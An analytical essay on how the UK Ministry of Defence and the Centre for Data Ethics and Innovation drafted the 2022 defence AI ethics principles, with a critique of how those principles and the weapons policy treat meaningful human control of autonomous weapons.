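# Human control of autonomous systems in defence and government: the principles proposed by the CDEI and defence workshops

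## Background: the CDEI, the Ministry of Defence and what human control means

In June 2022 the UK's Ministry of Defence (MOD) published five ethical principles for its use of artificial intelligence in everything from office software to weapons. They are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ministry set them out in a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), and developed them with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a small civilian government body that advised on data and AI. Governments, campaigners and lawyers have argued for more than a decade about how much of a decision people may hand to a machine, and who is responsible when the machine gets it wrong. The principles are one response to this debate, which is most pressing for weapons but also applies to any public office where software sorts,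 scores or decides.

### The CDEI and its defence work

The UK government announced the CDEI in the 2017 Autumn Budget and set its terms a year later in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). The centre was to look for gaps in regulation, agree on good practice with others, and advise ministers. Its chair answered to the culture secretary. It was not a regulator and had no statutory basis, though ministers said they intended to give it one at the earliest opportunity. According to the UK Parliament's summary, *World first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, Labour's Liam Byrne told the Commons that a body that only wrote voluntary codes would not stop new algorithms from turning old injustices into new ones.

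By 2021 the centre's staff had grown from 3 to 46. The outgoing chair, Roger Taylor, wrote in the two-year review by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021) that the debate had moved on from choosing principles to making them work. The centre was now working directly with public bodies to help them do this. It had advised on the NHS contact-tracing app and was helping Police Scotland and the MOD. The review also argued for concentrating on the state because elected governments owe a special degree of accountability. A customer who dislikes how a company handles data can usually go elsewhere, but a citizen generally cannot opt out of an essential public service. Defence is an extreme case, since the people a weapon is used against have not agreed to its use and mostly cannot vote in the country that fires it.

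The ministry, for its part, was motivated by a 2018 review of national security, which had identified AI and autonomy as a major strategic issue, and by officials' worry that careless use would lose the armed forces public consent. In *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), the CDEI wrote that it had wanted to hear from the widest possible range of people, including critics of defence. A civilian body was presumably better placed to invite them. But the CDEI was hardly neutral. Its mandate combined ethics with innovation, and in the 2018 consultation charities and academics had asked whether a centre with close links to industry could challenge unethical practice.

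The government never set up the promised statutory body. In February 2024 it renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (*The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2024). A month later the minister Julia Lopez described the unit in a written answer as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Parallel Parliament, *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2024). The department broke the unit up in January 2025. According to the unit's farewell post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), public-sector work went to the Government Digital Service, work on AI assurance to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and research on public attitudes to a Digital Inclusion team. The post did not mention the defence partnership. Another minister, Ian Murray, later told Parliament that the change of name had not changed the remit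 (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025).

### Autonomous systems and the loop

An autonomous system is a machine that can operate for some time, within limits, without human supervision. Autonomy comes in degrees. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, quoted in an early Human Rights Watch report on "killer robots" (2012), distinguishes it from automation. An automatic machine runs through a fixed sequence in a controlled setting, like a robot arm painting a car. An autonomous machine also follows a program, but it works in open surroundings and adjusts its actions to what its sensors detect.

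An autonomous weapon system is, roughly, a weapon that selects and attacks targets after activation without a person approving each attack. States dispute the definition, and the choice of definition matters a good deal. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's evidence to a House of Lords committee, compares the competing versions. Since 2012 the United States has used a broad definition close to the one above, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopted a similar one in 2021. British doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for a system that can understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action without depending on human oversight.

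The Harpy is an Israeli munition that circles over a large area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. No operator has to pick the radar or approve the dive. The Harpy meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon but falls far short of the British one. The ministry says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but under the British definition this pledge may rule out very little that engineers could currently build. Enemark suspected this and recommended that the UK move towards the broader definition.

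A second set of terms describes the person's role in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. A modern car may contain all three. It proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm. Its adaptive cruise control brakes by itself, but the driver can override it. Its airbag inflates before the driver could intervene.

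Weapons are harder to classify. Human Rights Watch describe the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds and that the US Army first deployed in Iraq in 2005. According to an army publication, a human operator certifies each target, which puts the operator in the loop. According to the military analyst Peter W. Singer, the operator has only a veto and about half a second to use it, which would put the operator just barely on the loop. Human Rights Watch count weapons with so little supervision as effectively out of the loop. The labels don't show whether a person in a given position can do anything useful there.

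### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots* (April 2013) and directed it first at the MOD. A month earlier, a defence minister, Lord Astor, had assured the House of Lords that weapon systems would always be under human control. But the ministry's 2011 doctrine described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and judged this entirely legal if the system could be shown to respect the laws of war. Article 36 pointed out that somebody sets some parameters for every weapon anyone envisages, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. The group asked for meaningful control over each individual attack.

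The idea spread quickly. That same year the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns told the Human Rights Council that people must keep "meaningful control over weapons of war". IBTimes UK reported in *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* that, of 26 states, only the UK replied that existing law was enough. By May 2014 many governments at the UN's expert talks in Geneva had welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014).

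What has to be true for control to count as meaningful? Lists differ in length, but most come down to four conditions.

The person must understand the system and the place where it will operate. In a later paper for the same talks, Article 36 (2016) explained that a commander needs to know what kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets, how it applies force, and whether civilians are nearby. The group concluded that, for surroundings of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer running time make the outcome less predictable and so reduce control. For example, a munition is under tighter control when it operates for ten minutes over a stretch of open water than when it operates there for six hours.

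The person must also have time to check whether the machine has tagged the right thing before deciding, and the power to intervene by calling off or stopping an attack that has gone wrong. Enemark adds that this power should be part of the design. If an operator can hand the choice of targets to the software by flicking a switch, the control is worth less, because someone under pressure could easily give it up.

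Finally, someone must be accountable for the result. Article 36 extended this accountability beyond the commander of the particular attack to the people who build and maintain the technology and supply the information.

"Meaningful" is an obviously vague word for the human control required. UNIDIR conceded that it is subjective, and noted that when people dropped the words "over individual attacks", they no longer agreed on what humans were supposed to control. Some would say that careful design and reliable performance supply enough control without anyone approving each strike. Article 36 replied to the complaint about wording that every rival adjective is just as vague until someone defines it, and that "meaningful" was there to mark a threshold that states still had to define. That seems right, and UNIDIR observed that the laws of war already contain undefined terms, such as "unnecessary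 suffering", but the hard work of defining the threshold remains. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate", which it thought too dependent on context, but six years later the ministry settled on "context-appropriate human involvement".

### Responsibility, accountability and control

Most official writing on this subject blurs control, responsibility and accountability, but much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them. Control is the power to affect what the system does. Responsibility is a person's moral or professional ownership of an outcome. Accountability means being answerable to someone else who can demand an explanation and impose consequences.

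All three relations can be present in one case but apply to different people. Suppose a C-RAM gun fires on a civilian helicopter. The operator, who had half a second to veto, had almost no control. The officer who chose where to place the gun and when to switch it on had more, as did the engineers who decided what the software would treat as a rocket. But the army can call the operator to account, because the operator's name is on the duty roster, while the engineers may never be questioned.

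In March 2021, officials showed the ministry's advisory ethics panel a draft that treated control under the heading of accountability. According to the minutes in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021), the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo said that responsibility and accountability are different concepts, with moral responsibility underpinning accountability. Richard Moyes of Article 36 wanted accountability decoupled from control. Merel Ekelhof, a specialist in military AI, agreed that the two needed separate principles. But she doubted that control was a relevant idea outside weapons, since so many other tools already run on delegated or automated control, and that doubt will matter for civil government.

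A responsibility gap arises when a system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons could create this gap because the commander may not have been able to foresee what the weapon would do, the programmer and manufacturer are far removed from the event, and punishing a robot is pointless. An organisation can always formally close the gap by naming someone in advance. Enemark objects that blame must also be fair. On this view, a person who could neither understand nor interrupt the machine is a "predesignated scapegoat", and blaming them leaves the true cause of the harm unaddressed. If that is correct, making someone accountable without giving them control does not solve the problem.

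Formal control does not guarantee actual control. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when there is evidence that the machine is wrong. Enemark describes two causes. Operators may grow complacent because the system is usually right, or they may face so much information at such speed that they feel they have no choice but to trust it. More training in scepticism would not obviously fix the second problem.

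### The law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law governs a ministry's attacks whatever ethical principles the ministry adopts. The rules that matter most here are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect from it would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require planners to keep to both rules by verifying the target, choosing suitable means, and cancelling or suspending the attack if the facts turn out to differ from what they expected.

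The 2011 British doctrine treated a machine's ability to comply with the law as a technical question, very hard but in principle open to testing and certification. The group Article 36 rejected this framing because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and those are people. However well a machine matches heat patterns to a profile, it is carrying out a process whose legality a commander has to judge beforehand, not applying the law itself. On this reading, the law already implies that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without fresh human judgment. The group itself saw a weakness in this argument, which is that the law does not define how large "an attack" can be. A state could stretch the term to cover a week of strikes across a province and claim that one human judgment covered them all.

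Article 36 of the same treaty, from which the campaign group takes its name, is the main check on new equipment. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The UK carries out these reviews but does not publish them, which the campaigners complained about in 2013.

### Principles, policies and laws

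Who can enforce a rule depends on whether it is a principle, an internal policy or a law, even if the wording is the same. The MOD's five principles are commitments that the ministry made to itself and announced to the public. The ministry states in the preamble that they do not affect or supersede existing legal obligations. Journalists and members of Parliament can embarrass the ministry if it falls short of a principle, but doing so is not in itself an offence.

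An internal policy is more binding, at least on the ministry's own staff, because their superiors can hold them to it. In November 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI. The ministry's own report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), describes it as setting "more detailed policy directives". The policy database AGORA, in *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), summarises it as requiring the ministry's AI to align with the five principles and comply with national and international law. The ministry can rewrite the directive without outside approval.

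Law is different because outsiders can apply it. Courts can try a soldier for a war crime, and other states can accuse a government of breaking a treaty, whatever the ministry thinks of its own conduct. But no treaty yet expressly requires meaningful human control of autonomous weapons. On 18 November 2026, the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now to preserve human control. Within days, a UN arms conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed to opposition from the United States and Russia.

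## How workshops and expert consultation produced the five principles

The ministry set the five principles for itself, so their content depended on whom it consulted and how it used their advice. Its policy team, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, wrote the drafts. The CDEI helped to run a consultation and tested the principles on hypothetical uses, and the ethics panel discussed two drafts in March 2021. Several panellists wanted a separate principle on human control, but the ministry did not add one.

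### Research, interviews and scenario workshops

The Ministry of Defence began consulting in early 2020 or before. When the ethics panel first met, on 1 March 2021, officials said they had already spent over a year consulting, according to the ministry's minutes. The CDEI seems to have joined later. Its *Testing new approaches to responsible innovation*, a blog post from December 2020, is an early public notice of the partnership and gives the aim as a "principles-based framework" for AI across defence. The centre added that it does not dictate what its partners do. In June 2022 it said the partnership had run for the previous 18 months, which also suggests a start around December 2020. If these dates are roughly right, the centre joined a consultation already under way, and the ministry had a draft about three months later.

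According to a footnote in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence and the CDEI started with desk research and interviews about the ethical problems peculiar to defence. They then tested and revised the principles through more individual and group interviews, roundtables and workshops. The participants came from defence, industry, academia, civil society, law and government, and included frontline personnel. The two bodies also tested the principles against hypothetical uses of AI and the typical life cycle of a defence system.

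The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) ran a series of workshops using what it called a futures methodology. Participants in this kind of work sketch several plausible futures, rather than trying to predict one, and ask what a good decision would look like in each. The centre says experts from academia, industry and defence invented scenarios for military AI together and then explored which government responses would be most effective. The method suits a field in which many of the systems do not exist yet, because it gives people a concrete case to argue about. But the results depend heavily on who takes part. The centre had wanted to hear from critics of defence, yet its description of the workshop participants does not mention civil society. The ministry's footnote does, so critics may have contributed through an interview or a roundtable instead.

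The centre concluded from this research that an ethical framework should build on existing military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and existing ways of holding people to account, and that it should cover the whole life of a system, from procurement to deployment. It then identified three pieces of work: the principles, the ethics panel and a programme to put the principles into practice. The published text reflects the second conclusion and repeatedly refers to the system "lifecycle". That idea may have taken some time to reach the text, because in March 2021 the panellist Merel Ekelhof was still asking officials to mention the lifecycle in the overarching principle. We can only guess whether any other sentence came from a workshop, because neither body's account describes any scenario.

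The documents give different figures for the number of people consulted. In March 2021 officials told the panel that they had consulted over 120 individuals from over 80 organisations. Fifteen months later the ministry and the CDEI both put the figure at over 100 stakeholders. Both figures can be true, but one would expect the later one to be higher. It may leave out people inside defence whom the earlier figure included, or somebody may have rounded it down. Neither figure comes with a breakdown, so it is unclear how many of these people were critics, soldiers or suppliers.

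### The first draft

Later events are better documented, partly because the campaign group Drone Wars UK obtained the panel's papers under freedom of information law for *Military AI* (2023). The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2023) reports that, a month after the group published the papers, a senior official said the ministry wanted to publish its minutes proactively.

The panel had fifteen members by the time the principles were published. Five were from the ministry or the armed forces and five were academics. The rest included an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and one campaigner, Richard Moyes of Article 36. At the first meeting, an official presented five draft principles with a question about each. The minutes record the questions and many of the comments, but not the draft.

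| Draft principle, March 2021 | What officials asked the panel | Published principle, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Does the wording differ enough from the principles of humanitarian law? | Human-centricity |
| Accountability | Does the wording on context-specific levels of human control dilute the message? | Responsibility |
| Explainability or understanding | Which of the two sets a higher bar? | Understanding |
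| Bias and harm mitigation | Is it too narrowly about harms specific to AI, at the expense of wider harms from military action? | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Reliability | Would the language of safety or trust improve it? | Reliability |

The draft principle of humanity drew the most criticism. Humanity is already the name of a principle in the law of armed conflict, and Moyes and the consultant Darrell Jaya-Ratnam found the draft unclear and too close to that law. Mariarosaria Taddeo, the Oxford philosopher, thought it risked being a distraction, because nobody would dispute that military AI should be humane. The international lawyer Dapo Akande did not mind the overlap as long as the ministry did not hold itself to a lower standard than the law requires. The ministry's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, said the phrase "where reasonably possible" covered a lot of potential outcomes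 and needed clarifying. The published principle has a new name, omits that phrase, and mentions environmental effects, which the panel had raised at its second meeting.

The panel had less success with the principle on bias and harm. Moyes said the draft's idea of harm was too narrow. The published text explicitly limits it to harms "beyond those already accepted under existing ethical and legal frameworks", which excludes the wider harms of military action. Gopal Ramchurn, a computer scientist, thought the draft overemphasised bias, since discriminatory results often come from badly managed data. The final version does tell teams to curate their datasets carefully. Ekelhof complained that the principles read as burdens on defence and suggested renaming this one "equitable and safe". The ministry kept the title, but elsewhere in the policy it promises to "enable – rather than constrain" the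 use of AI.

For the third principle, the ministry chose "understanding" over "explainability". Explainability is a property of the machine, and an operator can fail to understand a system that an engineer could explain perfectly well. Officials have blacked out part of the panel's discussion, so how it weighed the two terms is unknown. The surviving comment is from Moyes, who wanted more detail in the principles on what the context-specific levels would look like for different uses. The published text lists kinds of knowledge that someone might need but does not match them to uses.

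Two requests about the principles as a whole would have made them more precise. Nick Colosimo, the BAE engineer, wanted them to state acceptable thresholds, set by weighing the chance and impact of a fault against the military need for the system. The final principles call for teams to set performance thresholds but do not specify any. Moyes wanted the text to make clear which parts were about weapons and which were about anything else, and the permanent secretary, Stephen Lovegrove, who chaired the meeting, also asked for a clear taxonomy. The published principles apply to everything "from battlespace to back office" without that division, though a separate annex covers autonomous weapons.

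### Whether control needed a principle of its own

The officials were right to ask about dilution. A rule about accountability is clearest when it has no exceptions, so that somebody always answers for the outcome. A rule about control can hardly be the same in every context, because a gun defending a ship against hypersonic missiles leaves a person far less time to intervene than a payroll program does. If a single principle covers both, readers may conclude that accountability varies with context too.

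Taddeo, Moyes and Ekelhof all advised separating the two. The minutes record a further comment, probably Taddeo's, that meaningful control was complex enough to deserve its own principle. They record few reasons for the advice, but Taddeo and Ekelhof had each published a position or were about to, and their arguments had different starting points.

*Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues, 2021), published that October, proposes a rival set of five principles. The ministry's own research programme funded the work, though the article carries a disclaimer that it does not represent ministry policy. One of the principles is human moral responsibility, and another is meaningful human control. The article offers two ways to assign responsibility. The "linear" way follows the chain of command and holds decision-makers responsible if they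 had adequate information about the system and its risks. The "radial" way is for harm that nobody intended. For example, a supplier's training data might have a small gap, a contractor's update might make the gap matter, and a unit might then use the software somewhere new. None of these acts is wrong in itself, but together they cause an accident. The radial way holds everyone in the network responsible, much as strict liability does in law, to give them all a reason to take more care next time.

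On this view, people can therefore be responsible for something that none of them could control. So a principle that demands clear responsibility does not secure control, which is the best argument for a second principle. Taddeo and her co-authors accept that control can vary with the situation, but they require at least that a human on the loop understand how the system works and be able to "unplug" it in time. They rule out "fire and forget" uses, where nobody watches after launch. Their principles cover support functions and cyber operations but not physical attacks, which they left for later work.

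Ekelhof came to the question from research on how air forces choose and strike targets. In a 2018 post for the ICRC's law and policy blog, she described an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely damage to civilians and a recommended weapon. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the strike. The pilot flies to within range, the computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch, typically without seeing the compound. The bomb then steers itself by satellite. The pilot does not gather intelligence or assess whether the attack is lawful.

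Ekelhof thought that control in such a mission is distributed among many people at many stages, so it is probably better to ask whether the organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions than whether that pilot exercises meaningful control. She published a journal article on the same theme the following year, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). If she is right, the person who operates the weapon is often not among the people who decide what it hits, which is a reason to write separate rules for control and accountability.

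Ekelhof doubts that control is relevant beyond weapons, which counts against a general principle of control. A rule that required human control of everything might forbid much harmless automation, or officials would have to weaken it until it required nothing. Taddeo and her co-authors disagree. They argue that many kinds of military systems have to work in conditions their designers could not anticipate, and that someone needs to be able to step in even when no force is involved.

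The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The minimum requirement, that somebody understands the system and can switch it off, is easy to meet for a program that reorders spare parts, so it would not outlaw ordinary automation. For weapons, it falls well short of the human control over each attack that Moyes's group wanted. A general principle of control would have needed at least two levels, one for weapons and a lower one for other tools, which would have meant drawing the line that Moyes and Lovegrove had asked for.

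The ministry kept human control in the second principle through to publication. It was there in the revised draft that the panel saw on 26 March, when the panel discussed whether to say more about the benefits of human control, according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes. The principle's title changed from accountability to responsibility, which fits Taddeo's advice that moral responsibility should underpin accountability.

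Under the published principle, a duty holder, the named person who accepts the risk, should accept it only if satisfied that they can exercise enough control. The advantage of combining accountability and control in this way is that, with two separate principles, a project could name an accountable person and show that somebody controlled the system without anyone noticing that these were different people. The philosophical literature often makes the same connection. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes the idea behind meaningful control as humans staying in control of lethal decisions and "thus" morally responsible for them. The Ministry of Defence later adopted nearly the same formula in *JSP 936*, where meaningful human control "therefore" brings responsibility and accountability with it.

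A single principle that combines control and responsibility can also cover both throughout a system's life. Conn and Bode (2025) object in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* that most of the debate starts at the moment of use and neglects the human decisions made long before it.

The drawback is that control becomes a means to responsibility, although people want it for other reasons too. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023) identifies five common purposes of human control, including safety, and argues that different purposes call for different institutions. A signature and good records may do much to ensure that someone answers for the outcome, but preventing an accident requires someone who can stop the machine in time.

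The published principle also lacks the minimum level of human control that Taddeo and her co-authors propose. The ministry calls human judgement over outcomes "essential" but lets the level of control vary with context, and it names no level below which it would not use the system. This seems a greater loss than the missing sixth principle. A separate principle would have been the natural place for a minimum, but the ministry could just as well have written one into the existing principle.

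### Trying the principles on imagined uses

At the meeting on 26 March, two CDEI officials presented their own paper. It set out the main ethical risks that the principles were meant to reduce and showed how each principle could apply to a set of use cases.

An exercise like this could test the principles against a hypothetical case, such as software that sorts hours of drone video and shows an analyst only the clips it rates as important. Under the principle of understanding, participants could ask whether the analyst must know what kinds of vehicle the software tends to miss. Under responsibility, they could ask who owns the risk if a discarded clip turns out to have mattered. If they find no answer in a principle, or find different answers, its wording needs work.

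The panel doubted whether the CDEI had chosen the right cases, asking whether its examples were realistic points of failure or whether existing rules on procurement and research would already catch them. Members wondered if the paper focused too much on systems in operation and too little on design and commissioning, when a project can already go wrong. They also discussed whether to add back-office uses and whether the paper gave enough weight to human error compared with dangers specific to AI. Someone suggested that the principles could become checklists for procurement.

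These objections were sensible. Imagined cases can show that a sentence is ambiguous, but they are much worse at showing whether it would change what a project team with a deadline does. The CDEI did not hold its workshops with actual project teams until 2023, after publication.

The panel then discussed a late addition to the agenda, the constraints the principles might place on defence. Members talked about "scalable autonomy", meaning systems that act with more or less independence depending on the context. They also discussed whether the ministry should distinguish the "hard ethics" on which laws rest from the "soft ethics" that shapes norms and choices. Two further points are blacked out, so the minutes do not show whether anyone thought the principles would make the armed forces give up something they wanted to keep.

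### From the last draft to publication

The panel was due to meet again on 5 July 2021 but did not meet until 7 October. By then the drafting was nearly over. Officials reported only minor wording changes after written comments from the panel, and said that the second permanent secretary had shared the principles with the defence chiefs. They planned to publish later that month, according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes, but publication slipped to June 2022.

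The Ministry of Defence later wrote on its web page about the panel that the members' expertise had "underpinned" the principles, which somewhat overstates their role. Taddeo told a House of Lords committee that members had so far only received drafts and given feedback, and that in an hour and a half of discussion they "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues, as quoted in Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023). If each of the three meetings before publication allowed the same time, the panel had four and a half hours in total, and did not spend all of it on the wording. The changes to the first principle show that the panel's comments had some influence, though they had less effect on the structure of the second.

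The panel had even less say on weapons. Moyes and Lovegrove had both asked for clarity about them, and in October officials agreed to review what the forthcoming document would say about autonomous weapons. The published document included an annex on the subject and the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". In the same document, the ministry states that the panel took no part in making its policy on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety, so the published wording that matters most for autonomous weapons came from outside the panel's work on the principles. At their next meeting, in July 2022, members discussed what the Ministry of Defence's minutes call a "subtle change of focus" to that phrase.

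The fifth principle exists in two versions. The official annex requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The summary that the CDEI posted on its blog the same day adds that systems must be safe and that these qualities must be "regularly monitored, audited and evaluated". The headline sentences of the other four principles match word for word, so the most likely explanation is that one text still contains draft wording that was cut from the other.

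A system can be reliable without being safe, like a grenade that explodes every time someone drops it. In March 2021 the ministry had asked the panel whether to add the language of safety or trust. The only comment in the minutes is from Jaya-Ratnam, who advised against trust because it is hard to measure. The principle omits safety, but the policy has a separate chapter on it and relies on the ministry's existing safety regulator. The absence of regular audits is harder to explain. The official text requires staff to regularly review and test a system's performance parameters, but its principle of understanding requires only that they be able to audit the system or its outputs. Anyone who read only the CDEI's summary would think that the ministry had promised regular audits.

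The ministry intended to publish a fuller account of the whole process in a joint report with the CDEI in 2022, but no published copy has been found.

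## What the principles require of human control

The Ministry of Defence sets out the five principles on three pages at the back of its 2022 policy statement. Each has a one-sentence headline and a few paragraphs of explanation.

- Human-centricity: teams must assess how an AI system affects people, for better and worse, over its whole life. "People" includes service personnel, civilians and the targets of an attack.
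- Responsibility: the ministry must establish which humans are responsible for a system, so that someone is accountable for its outcomes, and must define how people control it throughout its life.
- Understanding: the relevant people must understand the system and its outputs well enough for their role, and designers must build in the means for them to do so.
- Bias and harm mitigation: whoever is responsible for a system must act in advance to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended bias and harm, including when the system learns, changes or moves to a new job.
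- Reliability: AI systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure".

Only the second principle deals directly with human control, though the others support it. An officer can hardly control a weapon without knowing what it tends to mistake for a target, and knowing this helps little if the weapon behaves differently every time.

### The responsibility principle, clause by clause

The ministry acknowledges that AI may complicate familiar ideas of control, responsibility and accountability. Software may sort and filter the information that decision-makers see, take over a process that people used to lead, or keep learning after it enters service and so change from the version that engineers tested. The principle therefore covers software that only filters information as well as machines that act by themselves. An analyst who is shown forty images out of a thousand still makes every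 decision personally, but only about those forty. The ministry concludes that humans are "unique moral agents" and must always be responsible for the ethical use of any system.

That responsibility has to rest on a "clear and consistent articulation" of how people control the system. In practice, a project team would have to write down what the control consists of, such as a stop button, a boundary on a map or a commander's approval, and describe its "nature and limitations". This is useful because somebody then has to record a limitation, such as being unable to recall a munition after launch, before a unit depends on the weapon. But the principle only requires a description, so a team could meet it in full by accurately reporting that the operator has almost no control.

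The ministry lets the level of control vary with the context and the system, but calls "the ability to exercise human judgement over their outcomes" essential. Because this requires only the ability, an officer who could have intervened but never looked at the screen seems to comply. Judgement over outcomes could also mean either judging each result as it comes or judging beforehand that the whole range of likely results is acceptable. The ministry presumably means the second, which is much less demanding, because only that reading fits its own example of a weapon that fires faster than a person can react.

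The clause on lines of responsibility is much firmer. The ministry must define who is responsible and who owns the risk for every element of a system, from development to decommissioning. This includes redeployment somewhere new and systems that combine parts from several suppliers, so the firms that built or integrated those parts may also be responsible. Without clear lines of responsibility and accountability there "must be no deployment or use". An outsider with access to the paperwork could check whether the responsible people had been named when the unit switched the system on.

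Finally, the designated duty holder has to agree to take on the responsibility, and should do so only if satisfied that they can exercise "control commensurate with the various risks". This is the closest the principles come to setting a minimum, since it ties the amount of control to the amount of risk and means that a particular person should refuse if the two do not match. It also offers some protection against Enemark's "predesignated scapegoat", because the person who would take the blame can refuse the role beforehand.

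How much protection this gives is doubtful. The ministry wrote "should" here, although it used "must" in the first half of the same sentence. The test is whether the duty holder is satisfied, so two conscientious officers could reach opposite decisions about the same weapon and both comply. A duty holder may be too senior ever to use the system, and can then control it only through training, settings and orders. The ministry also does not explain what happens after a refusal, or what would stop a superior from finding a duty holder who is easier to satisfy. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence directive better known as JSP 936, did later make clear that a system's behaviour is not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder.

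### What the weapons policy permits

The principles apply to both payroll software and missiles. In the body of the 2022 statement, the Ministry of Defence also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. Under this rule, the UK may have such weapons, but only with suitable human involvement.

That involvement can be live supervision, where a person watches the weapon as it operates, or control through "operational parameters", where people set the weapon's limits in advance and leave it to work within them. The ministry joins the two with "or", so advance limits can be enough. It argues that people can keep "satisfactory and rigorous" control without watching in real time, and that insisting on live supervision could needlessly hamper a weapon's performance.

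Its example is the defence of a ship against hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or at least 1.5 kilometres a second. A ship that first detected one 45 kilometres away would have at most thirty seconds to identify it, decide whether to fire, and hit it. The ministry says it may need systems that can detect such a threat and open fire faster than a human could react. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, automatic air defences that react faster than humans have already been in use for over twenty years, and the UK operates one, the Phalanx gun.

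The example proves that live supervision cannot be required in every case, unless one is prepared to lose the ship. But it is an unusually easy case. The target is an object moving faster than any airliner, the ship is often far from civilians, and the engagement ends before the captain's picture of the surroundings can go out of date. The ministry's permission to rely on limits set in advance also covers weapons with none of these features. The ministry doesn't restrict it to defensive weapons or to targets that are objects, and sets no time limit.

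The statement does contain some restraints. The ministry's default is to team people with machines, and it does not believe that more autonomy necessarily makes a weapon more capable. It promises to decide the degree of autonomy and the type of control case by case, as systematically as it reviews the legality of new weapons. It also accepts that some concepts may prove impossible to deliver responsibly, though it names none. Members of the ethics panel thought this needed more. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Record of Decisions* (2022), they noted at their July 2022 meeting that operators would need rules or guidance on "red lines". In JSP 936 two years later, the UK Ministry of Defence explicitly declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It says compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and it thinks most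 concepts could eventually be made to comply.

### "Fully autonomous" weapons

In an annex to the 2022 statement, the Ministry of Defence says that the UK has no fully autonomous weapon systems and "no intention of developing them". This reads as a promise not to build a certain kind of machine, and it was one under the older British doctrine, which understood autonomy much more narrowly.

The current definition, in the annex, instead describes the unacceptable weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without context-appropriate human involvement. In a 2024 submission to the UN, quoted in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, the government similarly defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without such involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability.

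The pledge is circular when read with the weapons rule. Every British weapon that selects its own targets must have context-appropriate human involvement, and a weapon is fully autonomous only if it lacks that involvement. So any weapon the ministry approves under the rule is, by definition, not fully autonomous, however little anyone supervises it. The pledge therefore excludes only weapons that the rule already excludes, and the ministry decides what involvement is appropriate.

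The Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, counts as autonomous under the American definition but did not under the older British one. Under the 2022 wording, its status depends on how people use it. Human involvement would be appropriate if the search area were tight and the commander well informed, but might not be if someone launched the Harpy over a region that nobody had studied.

A definition of this kind has some merit, because control depends on use as well as on hardware. But it makes the promise harder for others to verify. Another government can judge what a munition can do by inspecting it, or at least by reading the manufacturer's description, but it usually can't inspect the planning behind a particular launch.

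The ministry could not easily go back to the older definition either. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence describes an autonomous system as one that acts on high-level goals and can choose between courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control", although these may still be present. This is very close to the old doctrine, but the directive sets rules for defence staff to develop and use such systems, so the description no longer covers something the UK has promised to avoid.

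### From control to involvement

In 2013, campaigners brought the phrase "meaningful human control" to the Ministry of Defence. During drafting in March 2021, officials were still asking the ethics panel about context-specific levels of human control, but by June 2022 the rule on what a weapon must have required "involvement" instead of "control". The word "control" remains in the second principle. "Meaningful" remains only in the annex on autonomous weapons, where the ministry opposes systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement".

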